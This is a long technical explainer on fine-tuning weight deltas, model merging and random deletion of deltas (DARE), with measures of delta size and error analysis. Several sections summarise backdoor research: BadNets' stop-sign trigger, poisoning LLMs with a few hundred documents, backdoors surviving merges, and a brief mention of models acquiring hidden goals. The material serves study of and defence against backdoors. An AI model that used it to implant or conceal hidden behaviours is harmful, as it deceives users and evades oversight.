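# How much of a fine-tuning weight change is needed, and what backdoors that survive model merging show about the size of implanted behaviours

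## Fine-tuning deltas, merging, backdoors and four meanings of size

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already had long, general training. A developer trains this pre-trained network (the base model) on a smaller set of examples, such as solved mathematics problems, to improve its performance on similar material. This changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that most of these changes are tiny in fine-tuned language models, usually within 0.002. They could delete 90% or more of the changes at random with little loss of performance.

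Fine-tuning can also implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. How large a weight change this requires depends on what "large" means, and there are at least four reasonable meanings.

### Adding and subtracting deltas

The delta of a fine-tuned model is its weights minus the weights of the base model, entry by entry. Real models have matrices with thousands of rows and columns, but a matrix with two of each is enough to show the idea:

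```
   base model         fine-tuned model          delta
  0.50   -0.20         0.51   -0.18          0.01   0.02
  0.10    0.80         0.13    0.86          0.03   0.06
```

Adding the delta to the base matrix gives the fine-tuned matrix, so anyone who has the base model needs only the delta to rebuild the fine-tuned model.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the delta a task vector and showed that it is useful for more than rebuilding. They multiply it by a number λ before adding it to the base:

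new weights = base weights + λ × delta

With λ = 1 the result is the fine-tuned model, and with λ = 0.5 it is halfway there. A negative λ moves the weights the opposite way, and Ilharco and colleagues found that this weakens the skill. They tested CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, on eight image-recognition tasks. Subtracting a task's delta from the largest CLIP model they used cut its accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0% on average. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test that served as the control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which made 57% of its outputs toxic. Subtracting that delta from the base model reduced the toxic share of the base model's outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, and it remained about as good at predicting ordinary text.

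Deltas can also be added together. When Ilharco and colleagues added the deltas of two image tasks to one base model, the result kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models. The best model built from the deltas of all eight tasks in the study kept 91.2%. The deltas of different tasks were nearly orthogonal (almost at right angles to each other), and the team suspects that this is why they interfere so little. Adding deltas requires models of the same architecture, and in these experiments every model also came from the same base.

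Combining deltas like this, without further training, is model merging. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives the formula in its general form, with a separate merging coefficient λ for each of the n models:

merged weights = base weights + λ₁ × delta₁ + λ₂ × delta₂ + … + λₙ × deltaₙ

Merging methods differ mainly in how they set the coefficients and whether they clean up the deltas first. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) reports that task arithmetic commonly uses 0.3 for every model, simple averaging uses 1/n for n models, and some newer methods use a different coefficient for each layer.

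Suppose a second model, fine-tuned from the same small base matrix, has a delta with 0.05 in the upper left and lower right corners and zeros elsewhere. Averaging the two models gives:

```
 0.5 × first delta     0.5 × second delta       merged delta
  0.005   0.010          0.025   0               0.030   0.010
  0.015   0.030          0       0.025           0.015   0.055
```

Averaging the two models halves each contribution, and in two of the four places it mixes with the other model's change. Averaging ten models would cut each contribution to a tenth. This scaling applies to every part of a delta, including parts that the person merging the models does not know about.

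### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

In *BadNets*, which has become the standard example of a backdoor, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to recognise American traffic signs. They added to its training data pictures of stop signs with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, labelled as speed-limit signs. The network's average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for one trained without the altered pictures, so a buyer who tested it only on ordinary signs would have no reason to reject it. But it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The team then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

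A backdoored classifier gives the correct label y for a clean input x, but gives a label c chosen by the attacker when the trigger is added to x. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears, which was 90.3% in the stop-sign case. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and it shows whether the backdoor has stayed hidden.

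The same two measures apply to language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Their attack success rate is the share of triggered texts in which the model switches, and their clean accuracy is the share of untriggered texts in which it stays in English. They also report near-trigger accuracy, the share of texts containing a string similar to the trigger in which the model stays in English. A model that switches after any odd string would score low on this third measure.

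In merging experiments the terms shift slightly. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, use "clean accuracy" for a merge of clean models only, and "backdoored accuracy" for a merge in which one contributor carries a backdoor. They measure both on ordinary test images, and count an attack as successful if the two are close and the attack success rate is high. (The backdoor vector of their title is the difference between a backdoored fine-tuned model and a clean one trained on the same task.)

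An attack success rate also needs to be compared with the rate for a clean model, because a trigger can cause some errors on its own. When Gu and colleagues tested a clean network on signs with the yellow square, its average accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 82.0%. The accuracy of a second network, trained to give such signs random wrong labels, dropped to 1.3%. Only the difference between 82.0% and 1.3% can come from the implanted change.

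### Four measures of size

The two small deltas from the merging example show the difficulty. In the table, the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

| | First delta | Second delta |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 0.01, 0.02 / 0.03, 0.06 | 0.05, 0 / 0, 0.05 |
| Non-zero entries | 4 | 2 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 |
| Norm | 0.071 | 0.071 |

By number of entries the first delta is the larger one, by rank the second is, and by norm they are equal.

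The simplest measure of a fine-tuning change is the number of **non-zero entries**, meaning the weights that changed. Sparsity is the share of weights that did not change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, left 68.5% to 96.0% unchanged.

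These counts are less reliable than they look because they depend on how the computer stores numbers. Most current models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.80, the values it can hold are about 0.004 apart, so rounding erases a change of 0.001. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, whatever their size. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a tolerance that grows with the weight, as the rounding does, and found 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged after supervised fine-tuning and 36% to 92% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged, but the contrast is weaker. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found that 77% to 98% of weights never changed in a first round of fine-tuning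 when they were stored in bfloat16, while practically all of them changed when stored in 32 bits. A zero in a delta can therefore mean either that training did not call for a change to that weight or that the change was too small to record.

The **rank** of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. In the first small delta, the second row is three times the first, so the rank is 1. For inputs x₁ and x₂, this delta adds 0.01x₁ + 0.02x₂ to the first output and three times that amount to the second. All four of its entries are non-zero, yet it has the lowest rank a non-zero change can have.

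Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, turns this into a training method. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze the base matrix and write its delta as a product BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. The width of B equals the height of A, and this shared dimension, r, caps the delta's rank. They tried ranks from 1 to 64 on two tasks with the language model GPT-3, whose matrices allow a rank of 12,288. When they adapted two kinds of attention matrix, rank 1 scored 73.4% at turning questions into database queries and rank 64 scored 73.5%. They do not expect a small rank to work for every task, and suggest that teaching a model a new language could need a much higher one.

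Ordinary fine-tuning has no such cap, and its deltas have full rank in the strict sense, so what matters is how strong each direction is, as measured by its singular value. In one fine-tuned model, Altaf counted the directions with at least 1% of the strength of the strongest and found 97% of the maximum possible number. Pure random noise gave 99.6%, so the delta looks almost like noise by that count. But the delta's stable rank, which is its squared norm divided by the square of its largest singular value, was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The two measures differ because the delta has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, and stable rank gives the tail little weight.

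The sparse deltas of Mukherjee and colleagues have the same pattern as the second small matrix, on a larger scale. They change a minority of the entries, but their rank, the number of independent directions, is 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum.

The **norm** measures how far the weights moved in total. It is most informative when compared with the norm of the base weights. The small base matrix has a norm of 0.97, and the norms of both deltas are about 7% of that. Altaf found ratios between 1% and 13% for seven published pairs of base models and their instruction-following versions. A low-rank delta can still have a large norm. For one attention matrix in GPT-3, Hu and colleagues report a norm of 6.91 for a rank-4 delta and 3.57 for a rank-64 delta.

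The norm is also a poor guide to what a delta does. In two experiments, the direction of the change mattered far more than its norm. Altaf added random noise to a small base model, with the same norm as the model's real post-training delta. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the real delta produces a working assistant that scores 64.5%. Ilharco and colleagues had earlier run a similar control, in which random vectors with the same norm as their deltas did much less damage. CLIP's accuracy on the target tasks fell only from 64.8% to 60.9%, and GPT-2's toxicity did not change. Perhaps Ilharco and colleagues' fine-tuning had changed the weights less relative to the weights' size, though neither they nor Altaf tested this.

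The last measure, **bits**, is the length of the shortest message that would let someone who already has the base model reconstruct the delta. Any regularity in the delta can shorten this message, not just zeros or low rank. A 1,000-by-1,000 version of the first small delta has a million non-zero entries, but 2,000 numbers describe it (one column and one row). A version of the second delta at that size has 1,000 non-zero entries and full rank, but the message needs only one number and the instruction to repeat it along the diagonal.

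In practice nobody can compute the shortest possible message, so researchers report the size of the smallest file they managed to make. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, needed to send a model with 7 billion weights across a network after every step of reinforcement learning. The full model takes 14 gigabytes. About 99% of the stored weights do not change in a single step, so a list of the changed ones takes about 140 megabytes and reproduces the new model exactly. Hu and colleagues used LoRA at rank 4 to store the result of a whole GPT-3 fine-tuning run in 35 megabytes instead of 350 gigabytes. Miahi and Belilovsky describe a given delta without error, while LoRA trains a different delta that does the same job and is easy to describe.

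On all four measures, the delta that training produced may not be the smallest one that would have worked, so its size is only an upper limit on the size of the behaviour. For example, a behaviour produced by a full-rank delta may not need full rank, and a rank-1 delta that also produced it would prove that rank 1 is enough.

### Why size matters

If a hidden behaviour needs only a small change to the weights, an attacker may be able to add it without disturbing anything else the model does. The behaviour may also be hard to find, depending on how the size of the change is measured. A change to a few hundred weights is easy to overlook among billions, while a strong change of rank 1 could stand out in the singular values. Training might also produce such a behaviour easily without anyone intending it, which is why the question comes up in the debate over whether models could acquire hidden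 goals. Backdoors can be implanted with little data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after a trigger, and for the largest model those documents were 0.00016% of the training text. That result does not show how much the weights had to change.

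## Deleting most of a delta at random

Yu and colleagues first posted their deletion experiments in November 2023, and much of the later work starts from them. They named their method DARE, for "drop and rescale". It needs only the weights of the base model and the fine-tuned model, with no data and no further training, and it has three steps:

1. Go through the delta entry by entry and set each entry to zero with probability p, the drop rate.
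2. Multiply every remaining entry by 1/(1 − p).
3. Add the result to the base model.

The multiplier is 2 at a drop rate of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. For the first of the two small deltas above, one possible outcome at a drop rate of 0.5 is:

```
     delta           after dropping     after rescaling      new model
  0.01   0.02         0      0.02         0      0.04       0.50  -0.16
  0.03   0.06         0.03   0            0.06   0          0.16   0.80
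```

All four entries are now wrong, because two are missing and two are twice their proper size. But each is right on average over many random draws, since an entry w becomes w/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise, which gives an average of (1 − p) × w/(1 − p) = w. Each output of a weight matrix is a sum over a whole row of entries, often thousands, each multiplied by an input, so the expected value of the sum is the same as before the deletion. Yu and colleagues give this as the reason the method works. In any single draw, the sum still differs from its expected value, and the average alone isn't enough to work out by how much.

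Deleting most of a delta reduces its number of non-zero entries and its file size, but not necessarily its rank or norm. In the example, the number of non-zero entries falls from four to two, but the rank rises from 1 to 2 because the second row is no longer a multiple of the first. The norm barely changes in this draw. Over many draws, the squared norm grows on average by the factor 1/(1 − p), so at a drop rate of 0.9 the norm becomes about 3.2 times as large. The file is smaller because it needs to hold only the surviving values and a single starting number, from which a random-number generator can recreate the pattern of dropped entries.

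### The original results

Yu and colleagues tested the text-generating models WizardLM, which follows general instructions, WizardMath and WizardCoder-Python. These have between 7 and 70 billion weights (the "7B" or "70B" in their names) and are fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Code Llama. The team used AlpacaEval to test instruction following, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems) to test mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP to test short programming tasks. They also fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two much smaller and older models for analysing text, on the eight tasks of the GLUE benchmark. They raised the drop rate in steps of 0.1 up to 0.9 and then tried 0.99.

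In nearly all cases the models lost little performance at a drop rate of 0.9. At 0.99, WizardMath-70B still performed well on GSM8K, while the 7B and 13B versions failed. Yu and colleagues conclude that larger models tolerate higher drop rates. But the larger model may simply have had enough entries left, since 1% of 70 billion is 700 million, as many as a 7B model keeps at a drop rate of 0.9.

WizardLM-70B did not fit the pattern. Its AlpacaEval score fell sharply at a drop rate of 0.9, although the 70B mathematics model and the 34B programming model tolerated that rate. Yu and colleagues suggest that following instructions is a harder and more general task, for which the delta's entries depend more on one another. They did not test this explanation, but later experiments with chat models found the same weakness.

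### Three controls

The first control left out the rescaling. Yu and colleagues compared the internal representations of WizardMath-7B before and after deletion using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. With rescaling, the similarity stayed above 0.95 even at a drop rate of 0.9. Without it, the similarity fell to about 0.85 at a rate of 0.5 and about 0.68 at 0.9. Test scores usually fell too, noticeably from a drop rate of 0.3 or 0.4. This makes sense, because deleting 90% of the entries without rescaling leaves the delta with a tenth of its average effect, as merging with a coefficient of 0.1 would.

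Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ImPart*, found a similar dependence on rescaling in a related method. They break the delta into separate directions and delete entries at random within those, sparing the strongest directions. Without rescaling, WizardMath-13B's GSM8K score fell from 60.20 to 33.21, and WizardCoder-13B's HumanEval score fell from 59.76 to 6.10.

The second control was magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest entries and keeps the largest. In most cases it did worse than random deletion, and the gap widened as the drop rate rose. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the combined contribution of the many small entries, which magnitude pruning removes. Rescaling the remaining entries does not fix the problem. In the small delta, the four entries add up to 0.12. Magnitude pruning at 50% keeps 0.03 and 0.06, and doubling them gives a total of 0.18, 50% more than the original.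 When Yu and colleagues added rescaling to magnitude pruning on 7B models at a drop rate of 0.7, the GSM8K score fell from 46.70 to 0.37.

The advantage of random deletion holds well beyond these models, though not everywhere. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) compares the two methods at equal drop rates:

| Model and test | Drop rate | Before deletion | Random, rescaled | Magnitude pruning |
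|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-13B, GSM8K | 97% | 47.31 | 46.70 | 3.11 |
| WizardCoder-13B, HumanEval | 97% | 58.50 | 53.90 | 47.60 |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B, TruthfulQA | 97% | 47.00 | 36.29 | 38.25 |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B, TruthfulQA | 95% | 45.17 | 33.54 | 40.02 |
| T5-base, eight language tasks | 99.5% | 86.37 | 85.90 | 63.97 |
| ViT-L/14, eight image tasks | 99% | 94.4 | 93.6 | 59.7 |

The two chat models did better with magnitude pruning than with random deletion, but lost a good deal either way. T5-base is far smaller than any of the Wizard models, yet it lost less than half a point with 99.5% of its delta deleted, so tolerance for deletion seems to depend at least as much on the skill involved as on the size of the model.

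Magnitude pruning can also far outperform random deletion when the delta is unusually large. *DARE the Extreme* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports such a case in MetaMath-llema-7B, a mathematics model that scored 64.5% on GSM8K before pruning. It scored 61% after magnitude pruning at a drop rate of 0.3 and zero after random deletion with rescaling.

For the third control, Yu and colleagues dropped entries from the full fine-tuned weights instead of from the delta. Dropping 10% cut the GSM8K score of WizardMath-13B from 64.22 to 0.38, the AlpacaEval score of WizardLM-13B from 67.20 to 8.56, and the HumanEval score of WizardCoder-Python-13B from 63.41 to zero. They take this to confirm that the knowledge is already in the base model and that fine-tuning unlocks abilities instead of introducing them.

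I think that word would be too strong for the evidence.

Base weights are typically much larger than the entries of a delta, so deleting a tenth of the base weights badly disrupts the model's outputs, whatever the delta contains. A delta that added something entirely new to the model could be just as small and as tolerant of deletion.

### What a good score after deletion implies

A good score after randomly deleting 90% of a delta's entries shows that the tested skill does not need most of them, but not which ones matter. If a second random draw, which keeps a different tenth, works about as well, then no particular entry is essential. The deleted entries may still all have contributed to the skill before deletion, just as a poll of a thousand voters can estimate a national election result even though the other votes also count.

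At extreme drop rates, the result can still depend on which parts of the delta are deleted. Deng and colleagues repeated the random deletion four times for a BERT model that recognises paraphrases. At a drop rate of 0.99, its average score was 79.96, with a standard deviation of about 6 points across the repeats.

The GSM8K score also measures only mathematical skill, not how WizardMath answers a medical question or responds to a phrase that never appears in a mathematics problem. Yu and colleagues did not test backdoored models. A backdoor might survive the deletion of 90% of the entries for the same reason that the mathematical skill does, or it might depend on the deleted entries, and the GSM8K score could be the same either way.

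Even for the tested skill, the raw score can mislead, because the base model may already do well without any delta. A fairer measure is the share of the fine-tuning gain that survives:

share kept = (score after deletion − base score) / (fine-tuned score − base score)

Yang and colleagues report all three scores for DARE at a drop rate of about 97%, which makes it possible to work out the share:

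| Model and test | Base | Fine-tuned | After deletion | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-13B, GSM8K | 17.80 | 63.96 | 58.91 | 89% |
| WizardMath-13B, MATH | 3.90 | 14.10 | 11.76 | 77% |
| WizardCoder-13B, HumanEval | 32.32 | 59.76 | 54.27 | 80% |
| WizardCoder-13B, MBPP | 62.70 | 67.70 | 64.60 | 38% |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B, IFEval | 19.04 | 33.64 | 24.77 | 39% |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B, AlpacaEval | 0.71 | 18.39 | 2.27 | 9% |
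| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, IFEval | 11.46 | 48.80 | 30.50 | 51% |

On MBPP, the programming model loses more than half of what fine-tuning added. It still keeps 95% of its score because its base model already scored 62.70.

### Random deletion before merging

Yu and colleagues thought that deleting entries before a merge might reduce interference between models, because two deltas that are mostly zeros rarely change the same weight. Rescaling keeps each model's average contribution at the level set by the merging coefficient, so deletion changes how the contributions overlap but not their average strength.

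The team merged WizardLM-13B, WizardMath-13B and a programming model, all fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B, in various combinations. The gains they emphasise come from comparing the merged model with one of its sources. Comparing merges with and without DARE gives a more modest picture. These are their three main examples, all with task arithmetic:

| Merge and test | Source model | Merged without DARE | Merged with DARE |
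|---|---|---|---|
| All three models, AlpacaEval | 67.20 | 69.03 | 69.28 |
| WizardLM and WizardMath, GSM8K | 64.22 | 66.34 | 66.26 |
| WizardLM and the programming model, MBPP | 27.60 | 32.40 | 33.00 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from merging. DARE increases it slightly in two cases and reduces it slightly in the third. DARE helped more with TIES-Merging, which trims small entries and resolves sign conflicts before combining the deltas. In the TIES merge of all three models, DARE raised the AlpacaEval score from 65.91 to 72.50 and HumanEval from 21.95 to 29.27, but lowered GSM8K from 62.55 to 58.00. For BERT and RoBERTa, DARE's average effect across five merging methods ranged from −0.03 to +0.84 percentage points.

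Later results are mixed as well. When Yang and colleagues merged a mathematics, a programming and a chat model, DARE raised the average score of task arithmetic from 40.51 to 40.52 and that of TIES-Merging from 38.28 to 39.21. *Souper-Model* (2025) reports that merging with DARE and TIES severely reduced tool-use performance compared with a simple average of carefully selected models.

The drop rates that work best in merging also tend to be well below 0.9. Yu and colleagues used a drop rate of 0.5 for a merged 7B model that reached first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, in January 2024. In *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025), merges of models based on Gemma-2-9b did best at 0.3. The success of such merges is therefore not evidence that 90% of each delta is unnecessary.

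### Whether the 90% figure holds for newer models

The figure is reasonably accurate for the mathematics and programming models of 2023 but too high for chat models. Recent reasoning models have done much worse under random deletion.

Deng and colleagues tested deletion rates above 90%. With 95% of the delta deleted, WizardMath-7B's score on GSM8K fell from 54.90% to 47.10%. Abel-7B, another mathematics model based on Llama 2, fell from 58.32% to 37.30%, and a model they fine-tuned from the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B fell from 42% to zero. With 99% deleted, all the mathematics models they tested scored zero.

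A collapse under DARE does not prove that the skill needed the deleted entries, because a multiplier smaller than 1/(1 − p) brought back much of the performance. With this change, the Qwen2 model reached 30.70% at a drop rate of 95%. The same adjustment worked for a LoRA version of BERT, whose delta consists of few numbers. Deleting 90% of them cut its accuracy at judging whether a text is positive or negative from 94.27% to 48.05%, about the same as guessing, and the smaller multiplier raised it to 90.25%.

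The decline begins at lower drop rates for chat models. Yang and colleagues varied the drop rate for three 13B models. At 87.5%, WizardMath kept 95% of its fine-tuning gain on GSM8K and WizardCoder kept 96% of its gain on HumanEval, but Llama-2-Chat kept only 67% of its gain on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. At 98.4%, Llama-2-Chat scored 8.87 on IFEval, below its base model's 19.04. The team also reports that random deletion made chat models repeat themselves. They give two IFEval scores for Llama-2-Chat at a drop rate of about 97%, 24.77 in one comparison and 19.04 in another, without explaining the difference.

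Deltas from reinforcement learning may tolerate less deletion than deltas from supervised fine-tuning. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5-Math models with each method and then deleted up to half of each delta at random. The average score on six reasoning tests fell from 35.5 to 29.9 after reinforcement learning, but only from 29.3 to 28.4 after supervised fine-tuning. They did not rescale the remaining entries, so deleting half of the delta also halved its average effect. Either the missing entries or the smaller effect could account for the loss.

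In a second experiment, they discarded a random half of the updates at every training step, so that later steps could compensate for the loss. Scores fell by 4.23 points with reinforcement learning and 0.7 with supervised fine-tuning, so the missing rescaling alone does not explain the difference between the two. Still, *Learning to Foresee* (2026) found that on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own answers, improved reasoning considerably more than reinforcement learning did with a delta of the same norm. This suggests that parts of the reinforcement-learning delta add to its norm but little to its performance.

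The worst results for random deletion come from *D-QRELO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight recent models, including several from the Qwen3 family and several trained to reason on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Randomly deleting 87.5% of the delta removed an average of 86% of the fine-tuning gain from five of these models, while magnitude pruning at the same rate removed 53%. One reasoning model with 32 billion weights scored 67.50% on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition. Random deletion reduced its score to 8.17%, slightly below its base model's 8.33%, and magnitude pruning reduced it to 20.83%.

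Li and colleagues do not say whether their random deletion included rescaling. Without it, the delta would have kept only an eighth of its average effect, which could explain why the scores were close to the base model's. They attribute the scores to these models having trained on far more data, which made the deltas larger. Another method, which stores the sign of every entry together with a low-rank correction, still compressed the deltas to the same file size while losing only about 6% of the gain.

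## Why random deletion works and when it fails

Random deletion with rescaling preserves every output of a weight matrix on average, at any drop rate. Yet at a drop rate of 0.99, most of the mathematics models score zero. The average is taken over many random draws, but a user deletes entries only once, so the possible error in a single draw matters. Deng and colleagues raised this objection to the original explanation and calculated the size of the error.

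### The error in one output

Consider one output of a weight matrix with n inputs. Fine-tuning changes it by a sum of n contributions, each of which is an entry of the delta times the input it applies to:

change = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Random deletion turns a contribution c into c/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and into zero with probability p. The average is still c. The variance, which is the average squared distance from c, is:

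(1 − p) × (c/(1 − p) − c)² + p × c² = p/(1 − p) × c²

The draws for different entries are independent, so their variances add up:

variance of the change = p/(1 − p) × (c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²)

The typical error is the square root of this. The drop rate contributes a factor of 1/3 at p = 0.1, 1 at 0.5, 3 at 0.9 and almost 10 at 0.99. Whether the error is serious depends on the size of the change itself, which is determined by how the contributions add up. The table gives results for 4,096 inputs, the width of Llama 2 7B. In the first three rows, every contribution has the same size c.

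| Contributions | Change before deletion | Typical error at p = 0.9 | Typical error at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096, all of one sign | 4,096c | 192c (5%) | 637c (16%) |
| 4,096, of which 55% positive | 410c | 192c (47%) | 637c (155%) |
| 4,096 of random sign | about 64c | 192c (300%) | 637c (995%) |
| A single entry | c | 3c (300%) | 9.9c (995%) |

When all the contributions have the same sign, the change grows in proportion to their number, but the error grows only with the square root of that number. When the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and deletion disrupts this cancellation. Keeping a random tenth of the delta and multiplying it by ten then causes a larger error than removing the whole delta, which would cause an error of only about 64c.

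The typical error of 3c describes a single entry poorly because no draw produces an error of that size. At a drop rate of 0.9, the entry's change is deleted 90% of the time and multiplied by ten the other 10%.

All four rows follow from one quantity, the effective number of contributions:

N = (sum of the contributions)² / (sum of their squares)

N is 4,096 in the first row, 41 in the second and about 1 in the other two. The relative error is the square root of p/((1 − p) × N). To keep it to 10%, N must be at least 900 at a drop rate of 0.9 and 9,900 at 0.99. With 4,096 inputs, N can't reach 9,900. A model can still work when the errors in individual outputs are above 10%. Each output has its own row of entries, so the errors in different outputs are independent and partly cancel when a later layer adds up many outputs.

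Deng and colleagues also give an upper bound on the error that holds with a chosen probability. For drop rates above one half, the bound puts at least 95% of draws within about 2.7 times the typical error. The bound is safe when many entries contribute, but it fails for a single entry. If that entry contributes c and the drop rate is 0.9, the bound allows an error of 8.1c, but one draw in ten produces an error of 9c.

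### What survival implies

If a model still works after randomly losing 90% of its delta, that is evidence that the skill is spread over many entries rather than concentrated in the 10% that remains. Random deletion picks the survivors without regard to what they do, so a skill that depended on one entry would be lost in nine draws out of ten. A skill that survives repeated draws must depend on many entries that reinforce one another.

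A behaviour can survive random deletion even if it uses only a small share of the entries in the weight change. If it tolerates an error of half its own size, an effective number of 36 entries per output is enough at a drop rate of 0.9. Survival at that rate rules out a behaviour that depends on two or three entries per output, but not one that uses a few dozen out of 4,096.

Failure is harder to interpret. The skill may be stored in a few entries, or it may be a small difference between large contributions that cancel. The skill may also have survived while the errors damaged the rest of the model. Repeating the deletion with new random draws helps distinguish these cases, because a behaviour stored in one entry would usually disappear and occasionally come back far too strong.

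Large inputs can also concentrate a delta's effect in a few entries, even if its entries are all of similar size. In language models based on Llama, a few input positions carry values far above the rest. When Deng and colleagues removed the delta entries attached to one such position, number 1,512, from the mathematics model MetaMath-llema-7B, its GSM8K score fell from 64.5 to 48.0. Removing the entries for two other large positions, one at a time, gave scores of 62.5 and 65.5. Because a backdoor trigger changes the inputs, the same delta could have a widely spread effect on ordinary text and a concentrated one on text with the trigger.

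### Large deltas

Random deletion failed most strikingly when Yu and colleagues changed the model they subtracted to get the delta. WizardCoder-Python-13B was fine-tuned from CodeLlama-13b-Python, which Meta had made by training Llama 2 on a further 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly code-related text. When the team instead subtracted Llama-2-13b from the same WizardCoder model, deleting just 10% of the delta cut the HumanEval score from 63.41 to zero and the MBPP score from 55.4 to zero.

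When the delta is measured against CodeLlama, 80% of its entries lie within 0.00018 of zero, compared with 0.038 against Llama 2, a range about 210 times as wide. The typical error from random deletion is proportional to the size of the entries, multiplied by a factor that depends on the drop rate and is 1/3 at 10% and 3 at 90%. With the same inputs, deleting 10% of the Llama 2 delta should therefore cause an error about 23 times as large as deleting 90% of the CodeLlama delta. As a rule of thumb, Yu and colleagues expect random deletion to work when the entries stay within about 0.002.

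The control experiment, which deleted 10% of the full weights, fits the same pattern. Deleting full weights is equivalent to deleting parts of the delta when the base model is all zeros, so this control has the largest delta of all.

Deng and colleagues measured the deltas of four 7B mathematics models against Llama 2 7B:

| Model | Mean absolute entry | GSM8K before deletion | After random deletion |
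|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 0.00040 | 54.90 | 47.10 (95% deleted) |
| MetaMath | 0.00072 | 65.50 | 58.22 (95% deleted) |
| Abel | 0.00073 | 58.32 | 37.30 (95% deleted) |
| MetaMath-llema | 0.017 | 64.50 | 51.00 (10% deleted) |

MetaMath-llema resembles the WizardCoder case because its delta also covers training on Proof-Pile-2, a very large collection of mathematical text. The difference between MetaMath and Abel is harder to explain. Their entries are almost the same size on average, and so are their contributions once the inputs are included, but Abel lost 36% of its score and MetaMath lost 11%. Either Abel's contributions reinforce one another less or errors of the same size disturb Abel more, but the averages cannot show which.

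More training data makes deltas larger. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000, 300,000, 5 million and 14 million examples of the same kind, and the delta's mean absolute entry was 0.0005, 0.0011, 0.0015 and 0.0021 respectively. Existing compression methods performed worse as this value rose. It averaged 0.0024 across the eight recent models Li and colleagues tested, but was below 0.0008 for most of the models in earlier compression studies.

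They attribute the decline to the larger absolute errors that larger entries produce. These errors do harm because they also grow relative to the base model's own output, on which every later layer depends. The absolute error alone is an incomplete explanation, because doubling every entry doubles both the change and the error, so their ratio stays the same. An error of 5% in the change does little harm if the change is a hundredth the size of the base output, and much more if the change is as large as the base output.

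The size of a delta is also an imperfect guide to how much deletion hurts when the training methods differ. Yuan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning moved the weights much further than reinforcement learning did in every layer, yet the reinforcement-learning model lost more when they deleted half of its delta without rescaling. Reinforcement learning leaves many weights unchanged, but that probably doesn't fully explain the result. If only a fifth of 4,096 contributions were non-zero but all had the same sign, deleting half of them would still add a random error of only about 3.5%.

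### A smaller multiplier and a smaller delta

Deng and colleagues attribute DARE's failures to the multiplier 1/(1 − p), which becomes very large when the drop rate p is high, and to contributions with a large mean or variance. Their improved version, DAREx, addresses both problems.

The first remedy is to multiply the surviving entries by 1/q, where q is larger than 1 − p. The change then comes out too small on average, but the random error shrinks too. For a single output, the value that minimises the expected squared error is:

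q = (1 − p) + p/N

At a drop rate of 0.99, the ordinary multiplier is 100. For 4,096 equal contributions that all have the same sign, the best multiplier is 98, so changing the multiplier would gain almost nothing. If 55% of the contributions are positive and 45% negative, the best multiplier falls to 29. For a single entry it is 1, which means no rescaling.

In practice nobody knows N for every output, so the team tried a range of values for q. One way to choose among them is to test the model on labelled examples. The other needs no labels. It runs a single batch of text through the model before and after deletion and picks the q that changes the last layer's output least. For BERT at a drop rate of 0.99, this output changed least at multipliers of about 56 on CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) and about 30 on SST-2 (judging whether a text is positive or negative). In the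 formula, those multipliers correspond to effective values of N of roughly 120 and 40. The comparison is loose because the formula covers one output and the measurement covers a whole network.

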